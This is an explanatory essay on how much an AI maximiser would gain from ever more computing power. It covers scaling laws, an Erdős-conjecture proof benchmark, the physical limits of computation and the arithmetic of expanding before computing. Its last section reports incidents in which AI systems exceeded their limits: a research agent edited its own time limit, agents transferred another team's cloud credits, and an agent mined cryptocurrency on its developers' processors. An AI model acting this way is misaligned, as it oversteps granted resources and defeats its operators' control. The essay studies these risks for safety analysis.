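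Publicly traded Bitcoin miners cut their Bitcoin computing power by 15 per cent in the first half of 2026 and redirected much of the electricity to AI, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026). CoinShares estimated that a megawatt earned about $1.5 million a year in profit from AI and $0.5 million from mining. These companies may not be typical of the industry, since only about a tenth of the miners in Cambridge's survey said they had already moved some of their power to AI or similar work.

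The limit on mining moves with the price of Bitcoin. In August 2026 the price rose by about 25 per cent and revenue per unit of computing power rose by 24 per cent, according to Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*. If the price stays higher, miners can afford to run more machines. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?*, says that Bitcoin's consumption has barely moved in years, whereas "nothing caps" that of AI. The newer Cambridge estimate undermines his claim about Bitcoin, but his claim about AI is partly right. AI companies also have to pay for electricity, but no rule makes their work harder as they add machines, so more computers can produce more answers for everyone.

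Miners want profit, so they add compute only while it brings in more revenue than it costs. A machine that wanted only coins would have reason to keep adding compute beyond that point, because more compute would always increase its share. If its rivals kept their present computing power, it would need nine times their combined power to win 90 per cent of new coins, and 99 times to win 99 per cent. If its rivals gave up, the mining difficulty would fall until one laptop could mine every coin, and the machine would need the rest of its hardware only to discourage them from returning.

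### Tasks for AI systems

| Type of goal | Is there a maximum score? | Can finite compute reach it? | Can the system tell? | A task for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Yes | Yes, if a certificate exists | Yes, cheaply | Fix a bug so that fixed tests pass |
| Finite but enormous | Yes | Yes, in principle | Yes, but checking may be slow | Test a program on every possible input |
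| Counting | No | No | There is no end to recognise | Write as many theorems as possible |
| Optimisation | Usually | Usually | Only with a proof that nothing is better | Find the cheapest delivery schedule |
| Competitive | It depends on the rivals | Not while they can respond | Only until they respond | Stay at the top of a leaderboard |

Answering a question is a limited task when the answer can be checked quickly, as with "What are the factors of this number?" The question "What caused this company to fail?" may have a correct answer, but no quick check confirms it, so a machine scored on being right could keep gathering evidence. Similarly, fixing a bug ends if someone supplies a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards, but "make sure there are no bugs" requires either a proof about every input or an endless search for exceptions.

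A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a shared set of problems. If there are 500 problems with fixed answers, a system that solves them all has the highest possible score and can stop. The goal of beating the current leader by one point also has an end, but the goal of staying ahead has none, at least until several systems get full marks and the ranking no longer distinguishes between them.

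A trading system is limited in the same way as a miner if its score is profit after all costs, including its own computers. Designers can easily leave that cost out. If the firm pays for the hardware from another budget and scores the system only on its trades, the system can raise its score by using a million dollars of extra computing to earn one more dollar.

Speeding up AI research is the most open-ended of these tasks. No one could tell when progress had reached its fastest possible rate, and the companies doing the research compete with one another. Success can also make compute more valuable. If a discovery lets the same chips do twice as much useful work, each additional chip also adds twice as much. A narrower goal, such as making one training program run 10 per cent faster with the same results, ends when a test confirms both the speed and the results.

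These descriptions classify goals, and a system asked to speed up research doesn't automatically become a maximiser of research speed. But if a system treats its instructions as a score to maximise, small changes in wording can make a large difference. "Find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is a certificate goal. "Find the shortest proof" also has an end, but one too far away to be of practical use. "Find every consequence of the Riemann hypothesis" has no end, because each consequence leads to others.

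Limiting the length of the statements doesn't entirely solve this. A machine told to find every consequence of 100 symbols or fewer has a maximum score, because there are only finitely many statements that short, and a long enough search would reach that score. But the machine might never learn that the remaining statements had no proofs, so it could keep looking after it had found the last consequence.

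## How fast do the returns to computation fall in prediction and proof?

A machine that earns points for accurate predictions can always gain a little from more compute, but the gains soon become very small. AI companies have measured how quickly the gains shrink, to estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying to train it. Researchers know much less about how quickly they shrink for proofs. The best evidence comes from a 2026 test that gave AI models a fixed budget for each of 68 open problems.

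### Log loss and irreducible loss

A language model reads the start of a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its *log loss* on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was a half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen.

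No predictor can bring the average log loss to zero on ordinary text, since most sentences could continue in several ways. Similarly, the best forecast for a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, and its loss is 0.69 on every toss no matter how much computation went into it. This remainder is the *irreducible loss*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits log loss exactly into two parts. One is the entropy of the next token, which measures the uncertainty that remains even for somebody who knows the true probabilities. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only if they match.

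Irreducible loss depends on what the predictor can observe. A high-speed film of the coin leaving the thumb would make the toss easier to predict, so a machine scored on log loss could have an incentive to acquire cameras as well as computers. If it could also affect what it predicts, it could swap the coin for one with two heads and score perfectly.

### The cost of halving the error

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the log loss *L* roughly followed a formula, known as a *scaling law*:

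*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from too little training. The published fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

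Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 6*ND* in total. Halving the second term requires multiplying *N* by 2^(1/*a*), which is 7.7 on these figures. Halving the third term requires 11.9 times as much data. Halving both therefore takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91 times, as much compute. This is the least compute that can halve the reducible loss if the developer already divides compute optimally between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that division, under which the two terms shrink by the same factor.

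In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, found that the published fit was wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a graph. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, as one of them later confirmed, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. With these values, halving the reducible loss takes a model 7.3 times as large and 6.7 times as much data, or about 49 times the compute.

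Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On the corrected fit, its loss is about 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part, lowering the total by 4 per cent to 1.896. Another factor of 49 would lower it to 1.856. After ten halvings, which would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ times Chinchilla's compute, the loss would be 1.8174, still above the irreducible loss.

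A maximiser with no penalty for using compute would therefore continue past the tenth halving, but a penalty would stop it fairly soon. On the corrected fit, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the next unit of compute about 3,400 times less valuable, compared with about 800 times on the illustrative curve for a proof.

People disagree about whether returns like these are good. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that language models scale poorly, because the small exponents in the graphs of loss against compute mean that modest gains in accuracy take enormous increases in compute. But a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in ability. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as an older model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the data. The corrected fit puts their losses less than 0.03 apart. Chinchilla answered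 67.6 per cent of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects correctly, and Gopher 60 per cent.

### How reliable are the exponents?

Newer estimates of the computation needed to halve the error vary widely. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the same formula to two large sets of training runs, their own at Meta and an earlier public set called Farseer. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a fit for C4, a collection of web text. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the formula outside language, to models of particle jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

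| Fit | *a* | *b* | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same data | 0.348 | 0.366 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, web text | 0.353 | 0.353 | 51 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 72 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 234 times |
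| *Predict before you train*, particle jets | 0.225 | 0.059 | 2.7 million times |

The last figure is very uncertain, because all the runs used to estimate it were small and the fit couldn't determine the floor. But it shows that a law of the same form can describe a task where more compute helps far less.

Some of the disagreement comes from the floor, which is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Many published curves leave it out and treat the whole loss as a power of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys such curves and finds exponents of about 0.05. With an exponent that small, halving the loss would take around a million times the compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to one family of models with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two.

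Videau and colleagues also tried a formula that raises the sum of the two reducible terms to a power *k*. It predicted held-out runs better than the older formula, with *k* between 0.31 and 0.45. It also lowered the estimated floor, *E*, from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on their own. A lower floor leaves more loss to remove, but the loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Halving the reducible part would take roughly 740 times the compute on their own runs and 15,000 times on Farseer.

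They warn against concluding that the floor is close to zero. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they can't tell a fixed floor from a part of the loss that is still falling very slowly. A maximiser would face the same uncertainty, and as long as it gave some probability to the lower floor, it would expect more from extra compute than someone who was sure of the higher floor.

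Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that curves that fit the same data about equally well can give very different forecasts. They applied the standard method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Poor fitting caused part of this gap, but in a synthetic example, two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

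Forecasts have sometimes worked well over a long range. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The fit included a floor on the loss and used models trained consistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the runs behind it, since different experiments give different slopes.

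### Scarce data and chaotic weather

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more data. With a fixed amount of text, the third term stays the same however large the model becomes. On the corrected fit, an infinitely large model trained once on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892. A developer with enough text could reach a loss almost as low with 49 times Chinchilla's compute. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but each pass helps less than the one before. A maximiser that ran short of text would therefore want new data more than new chips.

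Weather forecasting is limited instead by chaos. The atmosphere follows known physical laws, but small errors in the initial measurements grow until they spoil the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then makes the forecast useful for only two more days. If that requires halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions and halving the time step, the computer has to do 16 times as much work. Ten extra days would take about a million times as much.

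Even this may be too optimistic. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small weather patterns grow faster than errors in large ones. If the first halving gains two days and each later one gains half as much as the one before, all the halvings together gain less than four days. A finer grid also needs finer starting measurements, which a computer can't supply, so a machine scored on next month's weather would soon gain more from better measurements than from more processors.

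### Trying the same problem many times

Unlike prediction, proof needs only one success, and a system that fails can try again. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) found that an open model fixed 15.9 per cent of the software faults in a standard collection with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each fault, at least one attempt was correct for 56 per cent of them. These gains depend on being able to recognise a correct answer. When Brown and colleagues had no automatic check and chose the most common answer, the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

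For a single problem, the chance of success should rise quickly with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10 per cent, 44 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The average success rate over many problems rises much more slowly, because the easy ones are solved early and the hard ones remain. The table shows three invented problems, on which one attempt succeeds 50 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent of the time.

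| Attempts at each problem | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds 15 to 20 points to the average. A machine with one problem of unknown difficulty has to plan with that average, which rises slowly, as the illustrative curve does.

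Real problems vary like this too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of 48 very difficult mathematics problems in each of two runs. Together, the two runs solved only eight different problems. If every problem had been equally hard, they should have solved about eleven.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Those 48 problems had known answers, but Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested AI models on unsolved conjectures. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists them, chose 68 conjectures from those still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

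Epoch tested five models on 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, without internet access but with an offline collection of mathematics papers. It could run code, check its remaining budget and pass parts of the work to copies of itself. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, which cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. The other four models settled none.

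Epoch corrected Astra's result for a pricing error. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices, so the test used an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. Epoch therefore counted a solution only if it cost no more than $300 at the real prices. This excluded a $405 disproof of a conjecture Erdős made in 1931.

Epoch then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model settled five of the conjectures at least once across all of these attempts. Together the attempts cost over $220,000. The model disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, and proved another in all four attempts. It settled the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts, and each of the other two conjectures in one of three.

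These results give a rough idea of how returns fall. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, since 68 attempts at $300 cost about $20,000 and settled two conjectures. At the real prices, the same run must have cost about $37,000 and settled three, or around $12,000 each. The remaining $180,000 or so paid for extra attempts that settled only two more, at about $90,000 each. Epoch hadn't designed the extra attempts to measure this, and it spent some of the money trying different settings, so the $90,000 figure is only a rough guide.

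The 14 successful attempts together cost less than $4,600, about 2 per cent of the total, and the rest of the money went on failures. Epoch tried 56 of the unsolved conjectures between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 1.7 per cent chance of success, all 172 would still have failed about one time in twenty. The true average chance of success could therefore be somewhat above 1 per cent, or close to zero.

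The test may also understate what the models can do in mathematics. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard results missing from Lean's library. A model also gets no credit for proving that a conjecture would follow from a famous open problem or would imply one.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Those solutions may have needed a better model, far more compute or both, and the list of solved problems doesn't show which. But it does show that progress can continue after returns have fallen steeply for one model on one set of problems. A machine with spare compute might do better to use it to look for a new method than to make a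 sixth attempt with the old one.

### Does a system trained to predict want to predict better?

All these calculations describe what a machine would gain from more compute if its goal were a low loss or a proof. When a company trains a language model, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The loss, called the *training objective*, helps determine what kind of model this process produces, but the finished model may have a different goal or none at all.

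Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues for this distinction in reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. In his view, the reward shapes how an agent thinks without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. The argument is at least as strong for a model that only predicts text. Such a model has never done anything that got it a larger computer, so training has had no such behaviour to strengthen. It can predict that a character in a novel will ask for more computer chips without having any use for them itself.

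But some systems do plan towards a score. The chess program AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves and favours those it rates as likely to lead to a win. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training could also produce a model that makes its own plans, because planning is often a good way to do well in training. The model's goal might then differ from the training objective. Selection for low loss therefore doesn't show that a model has low loss as its goal, and it doesn't rule out a goal for which computers would be useful.

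Developers can also make a text predictor part of a planning system by giving it a task and running it in a loop, as in the Erdős test. The agent in that test worked until it settled the conjecture or reached a limit, and on most conjectures it used its whole budget. The loop restarts the work whenever the problem is still unsolved, so the model doesn't need a goal of using more compute. An agent in such a loop is more like the proof machine than a text predictor is, and it would be even more like it if it could rent more computers.

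At present, the main users of scaling laws are developers, who rely on them to decide how large a model to train and how many chips to buy. Developers weigh the expected improvement against its cost, but the most they are willing to spend can still be very high. A company may pay for 49 times the compute to lower its loss by 4 per cent if customers value the resulting abilities, or if it expects a rival to do the same.

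## How much more could be computed with a planet or a solar system?

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 370 million billion times what the largest AI data centre can draw. How much this would help a machine depends on the energy it uses per operation and on how fast its task gets harder, and for some searches even the Sun's whole output would add little.

### The cost of erasing a bit

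In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer at temperature *T* must release at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat for each bit it erases, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it held before, the lost information has to go somewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, defends the principle against its critics and accepts that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics.

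A colder computer uses less energy to erase each bit. On a warm planet, however, a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to the warmer surroundings, and even a perfect refrigerator uses all the energy saved.

Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as chips could perform at the time. Each operation would still take about 74,000 times the energy of one erasure, because it has to switch dozens or thousands of transistors, each transistor needs extra energy to work reliably, and the chip must also charge the wires between them.

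### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, by not erasing anything. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, then runs its steps backwards to clear its memory. Bennett explains that any deterministic computation can be done this way if the machine keeps a copy of its input, and that the energy used per step can then fall towards zero as the machine runs more slowly.

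Experiments support part of this. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) moved bits around a ring of 256 superconducting junctions and used less than *kT* ln 2 of energy per shift, at frequencies up to about 1.4 gigahertz. The result is consistent with Landauer's limit, which applies to erasing a bit, because shifting a bit erases nothing. A second ring, which included devices intended for reversible logic, used about 16 times the limit.

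At room temperature the savings are much smaller. A reversible test chip called Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) reports that circuits of this type still move thousands of *kT* at each point in the logic.

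Reversible computing would let a maximiser benefit from more matter even if its power supply were fixed. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a chip that runs at half speed uses about half the energy per operation. The maximiser could then build four times as many chips and run each at half speed. Each chip would draw about a quarter of the power, so together they would do twice as much work on the same supply. With ordinary chips, a machine that already uses all its power gains nothing by adding more.

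### The limit for one kilogram

Even a computer that wastes no energy has a maximum speed. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, used a result from quantum mechanics to show that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most

2*E*/*πħ*

operations a second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total.

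Nobody is likely to build this machine. To use all its energy, the kilogram would have to become a plasma at about a billion degrees. Lloyd calculates that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, it would have to shed 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, slightly more than the Sun's output, to correct its errors. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's main limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for work done one step at a time.

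### Computers around a star

The best-known design for a star-powered computer is the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. Robert Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) describes it as a set of shells around a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The outermost shell radiates into space at a temperature not far above that of space.

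Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds little or no advantage in the nesting. For a shell at temperature *T* around a star with surface temperature *T*\* and power output *L*, he derives a maximum rate of

(4/3) × *L*/(*kT* ln 2) × (1 − *T*/*T*\*)

operations a second, if each one erases a bit. Only the outermost surface matters in this formula, so a single shell of the same size could in principle do as much as the whole nest. For the Sun and a shell at 300 kelvin, the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ a second.

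Such a shell would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, because a smaller one would run hotter. Cooling it to 30 kelvin would allow about ten times as much computing but require 10,000 times the surface area. Material would be scarce, since a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Wright concludes that the best use of scarce material is generally a small, hot shell.

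Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, considers solid computers the size of planets. In one of his designs, the links between processors take up more than 99.9 per cent of the volume. Light needs 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, and a present-day chip completes tens of millions of cycles in that time. Crossing a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun takes light nearly 17 minutes. These delays would hardly slow a search that splits into independent parts, but a calculation in which every step needs the previous result would gain almost nothing from the extra size.

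In a 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation, Bostrom cited Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second. In *Superintelligence*, he estimated that the stars within a mature civilisation's reach could power at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total.

### Fifty-eight doublings

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, built by Amazon for Anthropic, as the largest, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The Sun's power output is 3.7 × 10¹⁷ times as large, a difference of about 58 doublings. The difference is also about 58 doublings for the second-largest site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts.

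The table adds the gains from better hardware. It assumes that New Carlisle's chips are about as efficient as those Ho and colleagues used for comparison, and it treats all operations as equal, so the last two rows are very rough.

| What the machine uses | Computing power compared with New Carlisle | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output, present chips | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 58 |
| The Sun's output, the best ordinary chips | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 66 |
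| The Sun's output, one erased bit per operation | 7 × 10²⁴ | 83 |
| All the planets, at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter | 10⁴⁵ | 150 |

Suppose a machine has to find the one correct setting of a row of switches, and can only do it by trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the work. If New Carlisle can handle 80 switches in a year, a machine with the same chips, powered by the Sun's whole output, can handle 138. Running that machine for a billion years instead of one adds another 30.

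The prover that lists every string of symbols gains even less from extra computation, because each extra symbol multiplies its work by 100. The Sun's output would lengthen the proofs it could check by fewer than nine symbols. Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations would extend a year's search at New Carlisle by about 27 symbols. A maximiser that searched this way would still destroy the solar system for that tiny gain.

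If the work grows in proportion to the size of the task, the gain is enormous. A machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture one number at a time, using roughly the same amount of computation for each, could test about 370 million billion times as many numbers in a year. Many practical tasks are more like the example of the switches. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that steady improvements in fields such as chess, Go and weather prediction had required exponentially more computing power.

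### Why building first can be the fastest plan

A machine with a very long but finite task can often finish sooner by spending its early years on expansion. Suppose its capacity starts at *R*₀ and doubles every *d* years, and it computes the whole time. After *t* years its capacity is *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), and the work it has done adds up to

*R*₀ × (*d*/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

If the task would take *N* years at the original rate, the total work is *N* × *R*₀. Setting the two equal gives the finishing time:

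*t* = *d* × log₂(1 + *N* ln 2/*d*)

If *N* is a million and *d* is one year, the machine finishes in about 19 years instead of a million. By then it has almost 700,000 times its original capacity, and it has done half of the work in the final year.

The early computing therefore contributes very little. If the machine only built for the first 19 years, it would finish in 21. If computing from the start slowed its growth by more than about 8 per cent, building first would be faster.

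The same arithmetic applies to people who wait for better computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, any calculation that would take more than 26 months on current hardware finishes sooner if its owners wait before buying a computer. For a 41-month calculation, the best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which saves about three months.

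Waiting harms nobody, but it works only while somebody else keeps improving the chips. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument, warns that the improvement must stop at some point. If ordinary chips can improve only 200-fold for the same power, a machine that waited for the best ones would still need 5,000 years for its million-year task. To finish in decades, it would have to acquire more power and more chips.

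The record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, the million-year task would take about 12 years. But two years of growth driven by very large investments is weak evidence for another 12, and the formula doesn't account for shortages of materials or power.

A capped goal, such as solving chess, can still reward a lot of expansion. Scaling up from the checkers proof gave an estimate of at least 10³³ steps for solving chess. At a guessed 100,000 operations per step, New Carlisle would need about 130 million years. If its capacity doubled every year, it would finish in about 26 years, but with present chips it would by then draw about 90 million gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of the power Earth absorbs from the Sun.

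At the other extreme, even if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 6 per cent of a gigawatt-year, which is a generous guess, New Carlisle could supply that energy in three weeks. Doubling capacity every year would save only about ten hours.

### Where harm would begin

People would be in trouble long before a machine reached the other planets. The table doubles New Carlisle's power repeatedly and assumes the chips don't improve.

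| Doublings | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 gigawatt | 30 per cent more than San Diego uses on average |
| 9 | 530 gigawatts | More than the electricity use of the United States |
| 12 | 4,200 gigawatts | More than the world's electricity output |
| 21 | 2.2 million gigawatts | More than solar farms on all the Earth's land could supply |
| 27 | 140 million gigawatts | More than the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
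| 58 | 3 × 10¹⁷ gigawatts | About 80 per cent of the Sun's output |

The first conflict would probably be over electricity. Within the first nine or ten doublings, the machine would take a large share of a country's supply, leaving less for hospitals, water pumps and heating. Companies are already planning around the limits of the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre projects above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest, at several gigawatts each, are planned with their own off-grid power supplies, which ease pressure on the grid but increase demand for fuel and land.

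A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. New Carlisle's hardware would need about 100 square kilometres of panels, and after twelve doublings the hardware would need an area the size of California. Cooling New Carlisle entirely by evaporating water would use about 37 million litres a day, as much as 120,000 Americans use at home. Other cooling systems use much less water, but they usually need more electricity.

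Waste heat is the last limit on computing at the Earth's surface, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since the land would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but all the energy from nuclear power or sunlight beamed down from space is extra. If the machine with the million-year task used such sources, by the time it finished it would be adding about 1.4 watts of heat for every square metre of the planet, over a third of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After 27 doublings, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 75 °C, even without feedback from the atmosphere. The machine would still have 31 doublings to go before it used the Sun's full output.

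## Do today's AI systems take more computing power than they are given?

Occasionally they do, though no system described here built or bought its own computers. An automated research system tried to extend its own time limit. Agents being tested transferred another team's cloud credits, and the developers of one agent reported that it had used their processors to mine cryptocurrency. In the best-controlled tests, most models stayed within their limits in the great majority of tasks.

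These cases differ in how close they come to the Riemann story. An agent that spends its whole budget on useless work hasn't taken anything. One that changes its own limit gets more of a resource it was already given, and one that uses somebody else's computers or money goes outside its budget. The machine in the story takes computers because they raise its chance of finding a proof, so it also matters what the extra compute was for in each case.

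### Thinking too long and stopping too soon

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing more steps uses more compute and often helps on hard problems, but it can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests even when they reasoned for longer, so the researchers built five tasks to find out when longer reasoning hurts. They found that accuracy fell for some combinations of model and task, counting only drops of more than 2 per cent where the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Because they designed the tasks to provoke the problem, the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

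Models that answer questions about sound can have the same problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer, while a model with standard reinforcement learning became erratic. Rewarding good reasoning steps raised accuracy to 76.5 per cent. Penalising overthinking as well made the reasoning much shorter and raised accuracy slightly, to a peak of 77.1 per cent with a chain of about 35 to 40 tokens.

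Overthinking is poor evidence that a model seeks more compute. A maximiser would stop reasoning once it could predict that continuing would lower its score. A model that continues has misjudged how much more compute would help, or training has left it with a habit of writing long chains of reasoning.

Other models give up early. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models routine jobs on a Linux computer, such as configuring a service or finding a fault, with up to 25 turns for each job. On difficult jobs, xAI's Grok 4 Fast tried for four or five turns and moved on. It completed at most 43 per cent of its jobs under any version of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini completed 20 per cent under plain instructions and 38 per cent when told that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. Azarm and colleagues couldn't tell whether models that completed more under pressure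 had tried harder or cheated more.

A maximiser that was failing a task wouldn't leave four-fifths of a free allowance unused. In the Erdős test, by contrast, the software around the agents kept them working, usually until the budget ran out. How much compute an agent uses therefore depends on the model, the software around it and the wording of its instructions.

### A system that edited its own time limit

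The best-known case of an AI trying to get more computing time than it was given involves a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners. The system proposes machine-learning experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. According to their report, *The AI Scientist* (2024), when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code run faster.

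The extra compute here does seem to have been for the task, because the experiment needed more time to finish. The step also required very little planning. The system's job was to edit code until an experiment worked, and a time limit in the code can look like any other cause of a failed run. A programmer who gets a timeout error might change the same line, but would usually know whether somebody had set the limit for a reason.

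Two other incidents in the report used a lot of resources without any clear benefit to the research. In one run, the system wrote a script that kept relaunching itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its progress after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both look like ordinary programming mistakes. The developers had put few barriers between the system and the computer it ran on, so nothing stopped these mistakes early.

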